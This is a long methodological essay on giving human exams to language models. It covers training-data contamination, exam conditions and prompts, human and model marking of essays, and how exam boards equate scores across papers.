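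They also trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in a set of reasoning puzzles. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had never seen. When only four in 10,000 training examples were duplicates, which is their estimate of the natural rate, scores on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

This is a problem for OpenAI's method of removing the matched questions and scoring the rest. If practice on some questions raises scores on the others, the score on the remaining questions will also be too high, and comparing them with the matched questions will understate the effect of practice. Working through past papers is an accepted way for students to improve, but a model's improvement may not extend beyond the exam. Spiesberger and colleagues found no gain on a different set of detective puzzles, although the model scored close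 to chance on those, so they were a poor test.

Developers still rely on text matching. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a recent family of open models, searched the training documents for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) shared with 208 benchmarks. At most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data matched closely. It removed matching documents only for the 18 benchmarks whose results it reported, so someone who gives these models a different exam can't assume that its questions were removed from the training data.

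Researchers can also miss overlap because they don't think to search for it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of 450 logic questions shared a run of 13 words or tokens with the training material, because both had come from the same collection. The researchers had assumed the questions were used only for testing. Removing the overlapping questions changed the scores of different versions of the model by between 0.7 and 22.2 percentage points. Once their training data included English originals, the researchers also searched in both languages, which is a sensible precaution for anyone using a translated exam.

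Most people who give exams to models can't search the training data because the developer keeps it private. One alternative is to show the model the start of a question and check whether it can supply details it couldn't have guessed. Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023), in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, tried this with GPT-4 on 50 physics and chemistry questions from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. GPT-4 produced no such details, which is some evidence that it hadn't memorised the questions word for word. However, a model that can't supply these details could still have learned the solution from a paraphrase.

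### Comparing old papers with new ones

Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on papers from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. This doesn't require access to the training data, and it can detect the effect of paraphrases and forum discussions as well as exact copies. If a model scores 80% on the old paper and 60% on the new one, it may have remembered some of the old questions.

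But the new paper may also be harder. Arora and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 39.6% on questions from the 2016 to 2022 JEE papers and 33.8% on questions from 2023, which it could not have seen. They took the small gap as a sign that contamination was low, and noted that at least one of the older papers, from 2017, was easier. The gap is also well within the range of chance, because with about 65 questions from 2023, the standard error of that year's score is close to 6 percentage points, about the size of the gap.

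Balunovic and colleagues compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. To allow for differences in difficulty, they also plotted the scores of people at the same rank in each year. Suppose the candidate at the 90th percentile solved 50% of the problems in 2024 and 40% in 2025. A model that solved 40% in 2025 should then have solved about 50% in 2024. If it solved 65% in 2024, the harder 2025 paper explains 10 points of its 25-point drop, and something else must explain the other 15.

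Many models did better on the 2024 AIME than this comparison predicted, often by 10% to 20%. QwQ-Preview-32B beat the prediction by about 40%, which the researchers called a sign of extreme contamination. They repeated the comparison with HMMT, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students, and found much smaller gaps. That supports their explanation, because HMMT is less famous and its problems are less likely to be in training data.

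The method assumes that a harder paper is harder for models to the same extent as for people. This may be wrong, because the models in the study were weaker at combinatorics (counting problems) than at algebra, with average scores of 49% and 65%. A year with more combinatorics could hurt models without hurting people. The effect would be fairly small, though. Replacing five of the 30 algebra problems on an imaginary all-algebra paper with combinatorics would lower the average model's score by:

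5/30 × (65 − 49) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

A change in topics is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 10% or more on its own. The comparison also assumes that people at the same rank were equally able in both years. Determining whether the paper was harder or the cohort had changed requires further methods, such as using some of the same questions in both papers.

Chance is a bigger concern with so few problems. Each model attempted every AIME problem four times, and the researchers treated the 120 answers as independent. For a model that solves half of them, this gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 percentage points. But four attempts at one problem give less information than attempts at four different problems. If each problem counted only once, the interval would be about ±18 points, so a 10-point gap for a single model is weak evidence. The same gap in many models is stronger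 evidence, though they all faced the same 30 problems, which could by chance have been hard for all of them.

This comparison no longer works for the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the AIME and HMMT in 2026. A model that gets nearly everything right on a new exam paper has almost no room to do better on an old one, even if it has memorised the answers. Because of this ceiling effect, detecting contamination in such models requires harder papers. But if a model scores 97% on questions it hasn't seen, contamination matters less to the claim that it would pass.

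### When part of the paper is missing

A model may be unable to take all of a new official paper. Arora and colleagues used the 2023 JEE Advanced, released on 4 June that year, to compare GPT-4 with human candidates because GPT-4 had almost certainly not seen it. The version of GPT-4 they used couldn't read images, so they gave it the 65 text-only questions and left out the 37 with images. GPT-4 earned 49 of the 229 marks available.

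The human scores were out of 360, so the researchers scaled up GPT-4's result:

49 × 360 / 229 ≈ 77

The top 20% of candidates scored about 70 or more, and the top 10% scored about 97 or more. A score of 77 therefore put GPT-4 between the 80th and 90th percentiles.

The missing questions were worth 131 marks, and the projection gives GPT-4 28 of them for questions it never attempted. The researchers said that they were assuming the missing questions were of average difficulty. They also needed GPT-4 to do as well on picture questions as on text, which is a much stronger assumption for a model that couldn't see the pictures. Its position depends on how many of those 131 marks it would have earned:

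| Marks on the picture questions | Total out of 360 | Position among candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | Below the 80th percentile |
| 21 (16%) | 70 | About the 80th percentile |
| 28 (21%, the same rate as on text) | 77 | Between the 80th and 90th percentiles |
| 48 (37%) | 97 | About the 90th percentile |

If GPT-4 had scored nothing on the picture questions, it would have dropped out of the top 20%, though the two published cut-offs don't show how far. A model that guessed without access to the pictures might have scored even lower, below 49 marks, because JEE Advanced deducts marks for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

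The projection could also be too low. Across all the years Arora and colleagues studied, physics and chemistry questions were more likely to include pictures, so the text-only set had a larger share of mathematics, which was GPT-4's weakest subject. A model that could read pictures as well as text might therefore have earned more than 28 marks on the missing questions. But GPT-4 also made spatial reasoning mistakes on physics problems described entirely in words, so it's hard to say which effect would have been larger.

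With candidates' marks for each question, the researchers could have avoided the projection by adding up each person's marks on the same 65 questions and ranking GPT-4's 49 among those totals. This comparison would have covered only the text part of the exam.

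## Running the exam and marking the answers

Exam boards write detailed rules for how candidates sit an exam, but the rules assume a person writing by hand, and several have no obvious equivalent for a model. Whoever runs the exam has to choose an equivalent, and that choice can affect the score as much as the questions do.

Only some differences between a person and a model change what an exam score measures. Exam boards already judge which differences matter between human candidates. They may let a blind candidate have a law paper read aloud, because eyesight isn't part of legal knowledge, but they wouldn't let the same candidate bring a textbook to a closed-book exam. A condition distorts a model's score if it lets the model earn marks without the skill they are meant to reward, or stops it from earning marks for a skill it has.

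| Condition | Candidates in a hall | A model | Does it change what the score measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A fixed limit | Usually no limit | Little on multiple choice, more on essays |
| Memory | Whatever they have learned | Whatever it retained from a vast amount of text | Not for a pass, but it weakens inferences about ability |
| Search and other tools | Banned in a closed-book exam | Sometimes on by default | Yes |
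| Attempts | One per sitting | As many as the tester likes | Yes, if the tester reports the best |
| Instructions | Printed on the paper, after months of practice | A prompt that the tester writes | Sometimes |
| Pictures | Everyone gets them | Some testers remove them or describe them in words | Yes |
| Length of answers | Limited by time and the answer booklet | Limited only if the tester says so | Yes, on essays |

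### Time, attempts and pictures

The US bar exam lasts two days. On the first, candidates have 30 minutes for each of six essays and 90 minutes for each of two longer tasks, such as writing a legal memo from a file of documents. On the second, they have six hours for 200 multiple-choice questions, or 1 minute 48 seconds each. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) describe this format in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, where they gave the exam to GPT-4 without a time limit. On the multiple-choice questions, lifting the limit mostly removes an irrelevant influence on scores, because law exams aren't meant to measure reading speed.

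The time limit also discourages padding in essays. Olson (2019), in *13 best practices for grading essays and performance tests*, advises bar exam markers that they can generally ignore irrelevant material, because candidates who include a lot of it have already penalised themselves by using up their time. A model doesn't face this time pressure, so it can discuss every rule that might apply and earn the marks for those that do. A length limit is the nearest substitute, but testers often leave it out. Candidates in Brazil's bar exam get 150 lines for the main document and 30 for each shorter question, but Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025), in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, acknowledge that they didn't hold their models to either limit.

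If the exam is closed-book, the tester should turn off search and any other tool that candidates couldn't use. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argues that GPT-4 effectively sat the bar exam "open-book" even without search, because it had absorbed so much text in training. "Open-book" is a stretch, since a model recalls its training text imperfectly and the exam allows candidates to use whatever they remember. But the argument is a fair reason not to assume that a model understands the material as well as a person with the same score.

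Repeated attempts cause trouble when the tester reports only the best one. Suppose that a model passes an exam in 30% of its runs. The chance that it passes at least once in five runs is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

A model with a 30% chance of passing an exam "can pass" it but would fail most attempts, so reporting only that it can pass would be misleading. Katz and colleagues avoided this problem on the multiple-choice questions by running each version of the prompt three times and reporting the average of all the runs.

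Researchers have improvised most when exam questions include pictures. In 2023, Stribling, Xia and colleagues gave GPT-4 nine graduate biomedical exams from the University of Florida (*The model student*, 2024). The public version of GPT-4 didn't yet accept images, so the researchers described each figure in words. On a genetics exam with many figures, GPT-4 scored at most 44.6%, against a student average of 79.3%. On a virology exam, where seven of the 13 questions used figures, it scored 91.0% and the students averaged 91.1%. The virology figures had fuller labels and came from published papers, which may have been in GPT-4's training data. A description can therefore leave out information that candidates had, or do some of the interpreting for the model.

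Most leading models can now read images, so a tester can include an exam's picture questions. If a model can't read images, it is better to leave those questions out of both the model's score and the human scores. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, a study of the German medical licensing exam, did this and found that students' scores stayed about the same. The shortened exam was therefore about as hard for people as the full one, though this doesn't show how well the models would have handled the pictures.

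### How much the prompt matters

Martínez reran the multiple-choice half of the bar exam to check the score that Katz and colleagues had reported for GPT-4. They had tested the model with two prompts and at three settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. In both prompts, they told the model to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its top three choices, and in one they also asked it to justify its answer. Martínez kept both prompts, added two more temperatures, and ran each of the ten combinations five times.

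GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, close to the original 75.7%. Neither temperature nor asking for a justification had a statistically significant effect. The averages for the ten combinations ranged only from 75.0% to 76.6%.

The 95% confidence interval for the new figure was 74.7% to 76.4%, but this covers only the variation between runs on the same questions. Extra runs can't replace extra questions, as with the repeated attempts at the AIME, so the standard error for another bar exam is still about 3 percentage points, as it was for Omar.

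Martínez then tried two prompts that differed much more. The minimal one was "Please answer the following question", followed by the question and the choices. The other started from the best-performing settings in the first experiment and added several example questions with worked answers. Martínez ran each prompt five times at the same temperature.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Approximate scaled score, out of 200 |
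|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 70.9% | 150 |
| With context, a set format and worked examples | 79.5% | 164 |

The difference is about 17 questions in 200, enough to lift GPT-4 from the 70th percentile of July candidates to the 95th. We can't attribute the whole gain to the worked examples, because the longer prompt also said that the questions came from a bar exam and specified the answer format. The best settings without examples had already reached 76.6%, so roughly two-thirds of the gain seems to have come before the examples were added. That split is rough because each prompt was run only five times. Martínez also picked the best settings using the same questions, which slightly inflates the final score.

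Bar exam candidates have usually worked through hundreds of practice questions, so giving a model a few examples arguably puts it in a more similar position than giving it none. But trying 50 prompts on the exam paper and keeping the highest score amounts to giving the model 50 attempts. A tester can avoid this by using a different paper to choose the prompt, then using that prompt unchanged on the real exam and publishing its wording.

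The effect may not be the same size for other models or exams. Stribling and colleagues compared a simple prompt with one telling GPT-4 to act as an expert and found no significant difference across eight exams, though eight is too few to rule out a modest one. A model that already answers nearly everything correctly has little to gain from a better prompt. But for a model close to the pass mark, a difference like the one Martínez found could determine whether it passes.

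In the written half, Katz and colleagues also gave GPT-4 one part of each question at a time, lightly reworded as a complete sentence, because this produced more detailed answers. Human candidates see all the parts at once and must decide how much to write on each. Splitting the question removes some of that planning, which matters most on the longer tasks, where candidates must also organise a document.

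### How bar examiners mark an essay

A computer can mark multiple-choice answers, and the result is the same whoever runs it. Essays make up half of the bar exam score, and different people could give the same essay different marks. Examiners use an elaborate procedure to limit these differences.

Marking bar exam essays starts with the marking guide, or rubric. According to Olson, who directed the essay programme at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, markers receive a legal analysis of each question and one or two pages of guidelines on telling better answers from worse ones. The person who leads the training for a question bases these guidelines on at least 30 real answers from the latest exam. The Bar Examiner, the organisation's magazine, reports that hundreds of markers attend or watch the training workshops.

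Markers then calibrate by marking the same practice scripts until they agree. Olson recommends at least 30 scripts, with a pause after every five or so to compare marks and settle differences. Agreement can slip later, when markers get tired or when a run of poor answers makes an average one look better than it is. To catch this, examiners hide some scripts with agreed marks among the new ones. The Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel puts identical answers at regular intervals in each team member's packet. If members give one of these answers different marks, they discuss why and look again at the essays they have already marked. The packets contain nothing that identifies the candidates.

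The essay marks are relative. On a six-point scale, a 6 means an excellent answer compared with the others from the same state, and Gundersen (2015) tells markers that "context is everything". Examiners can't reuse essay questions to compare one year with another, because candidates would remember them. Instead, after marking, they scale the essay marks to have the same average and spread as that state's multiple-choice scores.

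Suppose that a state's candidates average 3.6 out of 6 on the written questions, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that their multiple-choice scores average 140 with a standard deviation of 15. A candidate who averages 4.2 on the written questions would receive:

140 + 15 × (4.2 − 3.6) / 0.6 = 155

A candidate who averages 3.3 would receive 132.5. Neither score can be worked out from the candidate's own essays alone.

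### What the simulated bar exam lacked

GPT-4's written answers went through very little of this. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, discussed each answer and agreed on a mark. They compared each answer with "good" answers from real candidates, published by state bars. Peers who saw selected samples gave marks at least as high. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6.

Martínez identifies several problems with how Katz and colleagues marked GPT-4's essays. They reported no formal rubric, and they compared the essays with "good" answers whose marks are unknown, so the standard was uncertain. Maryland's examiners describe their "good" answers as neither average passes nor necessarily perfect. The markers were experts in law but reported no training in marking bar exams, hadn't calibrated their marking on a set of scripts, and knew that they were marking GPT-4. Katz and colleagues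 acknowledge that they couldn't replicate the official process, and they published all of the model's essays so that others could judge them.

I would add the missing scripts from other candidates to that list, except that the researchers couldn't easily have obtained them.

 

Without those scripts, there was no pile in which to rank GPT-4's essays and no average to scale them against. Katz and colleagues instead converted the marks in proportion. The six essays are worth 120 points and the two longer tasks 80, so GPT-4 received:

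4.2/6 × 120 + 4.2/6 × 80 = 84 + 56 = 140

In the imaginary state above, GPT-4 would have scored 155 if official markers had also given it 4.2, so the conversion may have been too harsh. But the marking may also have been too generous, and if official markers had given it 3.3, it would have scored 132.5.

Marking errors are fairly unlikely to overturn the claim that GPT-4 passed. Its total was 297, and most states that use the exam require 270 or less, so the written score would have to be more than 27 points too high for GPT-4 to have failed in those states. Martínez agrees that this would take a wildly inaccurate mark. The claim about GPT-4's rank is much more sensitive to marking errors, because a few points can move a candidate past many others.

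### Two exams from 2026

Two more recent tests handled marking very differently. In the first, reported in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave a mock Thai bar exam to eight models and 42 people preparing for the real one. Three examiners each wrote one new question worth 10 marks. The people had up to three hours to write their answers by hand, under supervision and without electronic aids. The models had no search, tools or worked examples, and were prompted to write prose like a student writing by hand.

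The researchers copied the models' answers into the same kind of booklet the students used, then numbered and shuffled all the booklets. The examiners didn't know that any models were taking part.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 8 | 42 |
| Average, out of 30 | 13.12 | 12.04 |
| Standard deviation | 5.28 | 4.65 |
| Best score | 20 | 21 |

Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the models' best score, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest, with 8. The models' lead of 1.08 marks is small compared with its standard error:

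√(5.28²/8 + 4.65²/42) ≈ 2.0

The averages give no real evidence that either group was better, and the models' average would have been different with another choice of eight models. The pass mark was 15. Akarajaradwong and colleagues count two passes among the models, but their table shows three totals above 15 (20, 20 and 16). By that count, 38% of the models passed, compared with 36% of the people.

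The marking scheme was the weak point. For each question, one examiner marked all 50 answers, and the three examiners didn't calibrate beforehand. The researchers chose not to have them calibrate because Thai examiners don't normally do so before each session, and the study was partly about how much examiners disagree. When all three marked a sample of 15 answers, they mostly gave similar marks. But on three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, one examiner gave 1, 1 and 2, while the others gave between 6 and 8. The official regulation doesn't cover such answers.

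If the strict examiner had marked that question for everybody, those three candidates would have lost between four and six marks, enough to turn a comfortable pass into a fail. The comparison between models and people is safer than any individual's result, because the same examiner marked both groups on each question. It would shift only if one group left out the citation more often than the other, but with just three questions, one such difference could matter a lot.

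The other test used far more of a real exam but had weaker controls. In June 2026, Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) gave eight models the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, as candidates in Guangdong province take it (*广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评*, 2026). Its testers used the web version of each model at its deepest thinking setting and gave every model the same prompt and a single attempt. Two experienced teachers marked the essays and long answers independently, without knowing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for first in the physics track with 708 out of 750.

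The newspaper reconstructed the exam papers by cross-checking several versions that had circulated online, and warned that they might not match the official text exactly. It couldn't get the full Guangdong geography paper, so it used one from Shandong province that it considered similar in difficulty. This affects only the history-track totals, because the physics track combined physics with chemistry and biology. The newspaper didn't report whether the web versions of the models could search for answers.

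The same teachers marked all eight models' answers to the same questions, so the test is a reasonable comparison of the models with one another. Comparing them with Guangdong's candidates is harder. The newspaper mentions no student scripts among those the teachers marked, so "blind" here meant that the teachers didn't know which model wrote an answer, whereas markers of the Thai exam didn't know that any answer came from a model. The teachers followed the official marking criteria, but without students' essays among the scripts, nobody can check whether they were as strict as the official markers.

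The markers' deductions show that they applied some of the exam's rules. The best Chinese essay, by Qwen 3.7 Max, earned 57 marks and lost one for running to 1,228 characters. On a hard mathematics question, Spark X2 lost two of the 17 marks for using university notation in one place. Checking only the final result would have missed the notation.

### Letting a model do the marking

Paying examiners to mark hundreds of essays is expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to do it, sometimes with very good results. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) tested models on 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in the UK take at 16. Two examiners had marked each answer. The best models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other, even on English essays and messy handwritten mathematics.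 The researchers work for Medly AI, a company with an interest in the subject. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports similar success with trial exam essays from two national cohorts in Estonia, where automated marks tended to fall within the range of human marks.

University work has proved harder to mark. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. They measured agreement with human markers using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. The highest kappa was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. No model or prompt was best at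 all three universities, so a model that marks one exam well needs to be checked again before it marks another.

The models also gave marks closer to the middle than people did. They marked work that people had given less than 50 about 12 points higher, and first-class work about 12 points lower. Some of this would happen with a second human marker, because some of the lowest marks were low by chance. But the models' marks were also much less spread out than the human marks, which chance doesn't explain. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3. If a model's essays deserved 80 and the students' deserved 60, such a marker might put them only 5 or 6 points apart.

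Other biases could favour the model being tested. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite earlier research showing that model markers tend to prefer long answers and answers they wrote themselves. Corsi and colleagues found that machine marks were associated with 20 of 33 measured features of the text, most of them linguistic, compared with five for human marks. Models usually write fluent, well-organised prose even when the content is wrong, so a marker that rewards fluency could overrate them. The evidence from Corsi and colleagues is indirect because students wrote all the assignments, as coursework or exam submissions. The pattern was also weaker at Nottingham.

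Using several models as markers doesn't necessarily help, because their agreement can make a debatable judgement look settled. In Corsi's experiment, all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. In the Thai study, 26 models marked the disputed answers. Most agreed with the two lenient examiners, and none consistently adopted the strict examiner's reading.

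Researchers who use a model as a marker sometimes do little to check its marking. Pires and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to mark four models on 21 Brazilian bar papers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed all 21. They checked o1 on just three scripts by real candidates. It came within 0.2 of the official total on two of them, but gave 7.50 to the third, which examiners had given 6.10. The pass mark is 6, and all three scripts had passed, so the check couldn't show whether o1 would fail a bad one. The researchers acknowledge this and call for official examiners to mark the models' answers too.

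Even close agreement on students' scripts wouldn't be enough for comparing models with people, because the marker might treat the two differently. A tester can measure this by having trained examiners blindly mark a sample of both, then calculating:

bias = (machine mark − examiner mark, on models' scripts) − (machine mark − examiner mark, on people's scripts)

If the machine gives models' essays 3 marks more than the examiners do, and people's essays 1 mark more, the models' scores will be 2 marks too high relative to people's, because only the 1 extra mark that both groups get cancels out.

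## Allowing for papers that get harder or easier

Even when the marking is perfect, raw scores from different papers may not be comparable. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, imagines a 40-question test whose average score rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, with different questions each time. The second paper may have been easier, or the candidates may have been better, and we can't tell which from the averages alone. A developer has the same problem if their old model scored 27 on last year's paper and their new model scored 30 on this year's.

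Exam boards adjust scores for the difficulty of each paper, a process called equating. According to College Board's *Scoring and Equating*, a 540 in mathematics on the SAT, a US university admission test, should mean the same on any date, even though the questions differ.

Rescaling each cohort to the same average, as in the calculation of Mina's 600, doesn't achieve this, because the same performance gets a lower score in a stronger cohort. It also hides any improvement over time, since every cohort has the same average however much its students have learned.

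### Giving two papers to equivalent groups

The most direct way to compare two papers is to give both to the same people. Half of them should take the papers in the opposite order, because practice may raise scores on the second paper and tiredness may lower them. Taking both papers doubles the length of the exam, so boards more often hand out the two papers alternately along the rows. With enough candidates, the two groups will be about equally able, and any difference between their scores will come from the papers. The SAT has used this equivalent-groups design since its 2016 redesign, according to *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025).

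Suppose the group that takes paper X averages 60 marks with a standard deviation of 15, and the group that takes paper Y averages 66 with a standard deviation of 12. Paper X is 6 marks harder on average. The simplest conversion, mean equating, adds 6 to every score on X, so a 75 becomes 81. Linear equating also allows for the difference in spread:

y = (sY/sX)(x − mX) + mY

Here x is a score on paper X, y is the equivalent score on paper Y, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation on each paper. For a score of 75:

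y = (12/15)(75 − 60) + 66 = 78

A 75 is one standard deviation above the mean on X, and a 78 is one standard deviation above the mean on Y. The adjustment shrinks as scores rise:

| Score on X | Equivalent score on Y | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 54 | +9 |
| 60 | 66 | +6 |
| 75 | 78 | +3 |
| 90 | 90 | 0 |

Predicting Y from X by regression, using data from people who took both papers, gives a different answer from equating. If the two scores correlated at 0.8, the best prediction for a candidate with 75 on X would be 75.6 on Y, since high scores usually include some luck. Predicting back from 75.6 on Y would give 69.6 on X, more than 5 marks below the original score. Equating has to give the same correspondence in both directions, so Moses rules out regression as a method.

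A straight line may still fit badly if one paper has, say, a cluster of very hard questions at the end. Equipercentile equating instead matches scores that have the same percentile on the two papers. Kolen illustrates it with two 40-question mathematics papers from the ACT, another US admission test. More than 3,000 people took them in equivalent groups. A 20 on the second paper and a 17 on the first were both just below the 50th percentile, so Kolen treats them as equivalent. At about the 70th percentile, a 25 on the second paper matched a 23 on the first. Testers often smooth the resulting curve because chance makes it bumpy.

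In Kolen's example, linear and equipercentile equating gave similar results in the middle of the range but differed at the extremes. This matters for leading models, which often score near the top. On papers X and Y, the linear formula converts a perfect 100 on X to 98 on Y, and a perfect score on Y would correspond to an impossible 102.5 on X. Equipercentile equating avoids this mismatch by matching the top scores on the two papers. But neither method can show how well a model with full marks would have done on a paper with harder questions.

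Boards repeat the process for each new paper. In another of Kolen's examples, a 30 on the third paper is equivalent to a 29 on the second and a 28 on the first, which converts to a scaled score of 14. Small errors can build up along such a chain. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) warn in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* that one mistake in a conversion can change every candidate's score.

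### Using shared questions when the candidates differ

A board that can use only one paper per sitting, and so can't divide its candidates at random between two, can repeat some questions from an earlier paper. These are called anchor items. Both cohorts answer them, so a difference in how well they do on these questions should reflect a difference between the cohorts.

Suppose that last year's candidates averaged 54 marks and this year's averaged 60, with a standard deviation of 15 both times. The two papers share 20 questions. Last year's cohort averaged 12 correct answers on these, with a standard deviation of 4, and this year's averaged 12.8. The new cohort is therefore 0.8/4, or 0.2 standard deviations, better on the anchors. If it is better by the same amount on the whole paper, the 6-mark rise divides into:

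- from the candidates: 0.2 × 15 = 3 marks
- from the paper: 6 − 3 = 3 marks

A model that scores 70 this year has done about as well as one that scored 67 last year. Taking off all 6 marks would penalise the model for the human candidates' improvement. That improvement does lower the model's rank. If scores follow the normal distribution, a 67 would have been at about the 81st percentile last year, while a 70 is at about the 75th this year.

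In an example from Kolen, group A averages 72 on one 100-question paper and group B averages 77 on another. On the 20 questions the papers share, called anchors, group A gets 65% right and group B gets 75%. If B's advantage on the anchors carries over in full to the rest of the paper, B is 10 marks better. It scored only 5 marks higher, so its paper must have been 5 marks harder. Small changes to the assumption that the advantage carries over in full can change the result a lot.

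But an anchor score is an imperfect guide to a score on the whole paper. The Tucker method, a standard way to allow for this, uses the relationship between anchor scores and total scores to estimate how each group would have done on the other paper. Kolen supposes that this method estimates that group B is only 4 marks ahead. Group B's paper would then be 1 mark easier, the opposite of the first conclusion.

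The anchors also need to resemble the whole paper. Kolen describes two groups that are equally good overall. The first scores 70% on one type of question and 80% on another, while the second scores 80% and 70%. Each group averages 75% on a paper with equal numbers of both types. But if three-quarters of the anchors are of the first type, the groups score 72.5% and 77.5% on them, and the board would wrongly conclude that the second group was better. Moses gives a long-standing rule of thumb that there should be at least 20 anchors, or enough to make up at least 20% of the test. Kolen also recommends putting the anchors in about the same position on both papers, since a question may be harder at the end of an exam than at the beginning.

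Leaked questions cause a different error. Suppose some of this year's candidates had seen the anchors online, so that the cohort appeared to be 0.4 standard deviations better instead of 0.2. The board would attribute all 6 marks to better candidates and miss that the paper was 3 marks easier. Every candidate's equated score would then be 3 marks too high, even if they hadn't seen the anchors.

Small cohorts make the split unreliable even when nothing goes wrong. With 50 candidates each year, the standard error of the difference on the anchors is √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.2 standard deviations, which is as large as the difference in the example. With 2,000 each year, it is about 0.03. Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever* covers the same range of sample sizes. The researchers divided real tests into pairs of artificial papers that shared some questions, then compared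 each estimated conversion with the one from the full data.

### Which exams have comparable scores

Whether anyone can compare a model's scores from different years depends largely on whether the board equates its papers.

| Exam | Does the board equate its papers? | How to read a score |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Yes | Same scale on every date |
| GRE | Yes | Same scale on every date |
| Multiple-choice half of the US bar exam | Yes, with repeated questions | Same scale on every date |
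| Gaokao (China) | No | Against candidates in the same province and year |
| JEE Advanced (India) | No | Against the same year's candidates |
| CSAT (South Korea) | No | By rank in most subjects, by fixed marks in English |
| Many school exams | No | By the standard of whoever set the paper |

The essay half of the bar exam benefits indirectly, because examiners scale its marks to the multiple-choice scores.

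Boards that don't equate usually give everyone the same new paper and publish it soon afterwards, which leaves no secret questions to reuse. This works well for distributing one year's university places, because nobody needs to compare applicants from different years. But it's a problem for comparing models tested in different years. The 708 marks that two models earned on the 2026 gaokao aren't comparable with a total from 2025, even for the same province and subjects.

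School tests can be even less consistent. Takahashi, Kuno and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Extracting Candidate Factors Affecting Long-Term Trends of Student Abilities Across Subjects*, followed pupils at nine Japanese schools through tests from two organisations, whose standards could differ. They looked for tests that ranked pupils differently from the others. In their illustration, the second and fourth tests correlate at 0.92, but the third correlates at only 0.50 with the second and 0.23 with the fourth, so they drop the third. This method can find a test that measures something different, but not one that is merely harder, because the correlations would be the same if every pupil had lost ten marks on the third test.

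An exam board without anchors can sometimes use other information about the candidates to control for differences between groups. The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to free equating software, mentions using scores from other tests for this. A researcher could also recruit a few hundred students to sit two old papers in random order, though volunteers may not try as hard as real candidates.

The English section of South Korea's CSAT is an example of fixed grade boundaries without equating. Since 2017, everyone with at least 90 marks out of 100 has received the top grade, and each lower grade begins ten marks below the one above.

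| Exam | Candidates with the top grade in English |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | 10.0% |
| November 2018 | 5.3% |
| November 2019 | 7.4% |
| December 2020 | 12.7% |
| November 2021 | 6.3% |
| November 2022 | 7.8% |
| November 2023 | 4.7% |
| November 2024 | 6.2% |
| November 2025 | 3.1% |

The proportion halved between 2020 and 2021. If scores were normally distributed with the same spread in both years, the average fell by about 0.4 standard deviations. The English of several hundred thousand teenagers is unlikely to decline that much in one year, so a harder paper is the more likely explanation. Without questions shared between the two papers, nobody can calculate how much of the fall came from the paper and how much from the students.

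A fixed mark sets the same standard each year only if the papers are equally hard. In November 2025, a smaller share of candidates earned the top grade in English than in subjects graded by rank, where roughly the top 4% receive it. A model with 91 marks would have earned the top grade in both 2020 and 2025, but it would have ranked in the top eighth of candidates in 2020 and the top 3% or so in 2025. To reach the same rank in both years, it would have needed a higher mark in 2020.

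### Checking the conversions in the GPT-4 report

The public approximations that OpenAI used to convert GPT-4's raw marks on the SAT, the GRE and the AP exams aren't equally good.

For the SAT, OpenAI used the score conversion chart from one official sample paper, which it found on the test preparation website PrepScholar. Unless GPT-4 took that same paper, the chart gives only an approximate score, because the College Board calculates a separate conversion for each paper. PrepScholar warns in *SAT Curve* that the chart from a practice test is only a rough guide.

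When a paper is unusually easy, the conversion from raw to scaled scores can differ noticeably, and each mistake lowers the scaled score more because more people have high raw scores. The Saratoga Falcon, a student newspaper, describes one June SAT on which "too many people earned high raw scores" and complains of the drastic effect of equating it. Still, a moderate error in the conversion chart wouldn't change a model's percentile much. On SAT reading and writing, GPT-3.5 scored 670 and GPT-4 scored 710, which OpenAI placed at the 87th and 93rd percentiles. At that rate, an error of 20 points would move GPT-4 by about 3 percentile points.

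The GRE conversion is harder to defend. OpenAI multiplied accuracy by 40 and added 130, calling this "the official formula", but ETS doesn't score the exam that way. ETS equates the number of correct answers, adjusting for the difficulty of the edition and of the second section, which the computer makes easier or harder depending on how the candidate did on the first. Two people with the same number of correct answers can therefore receive different scores.

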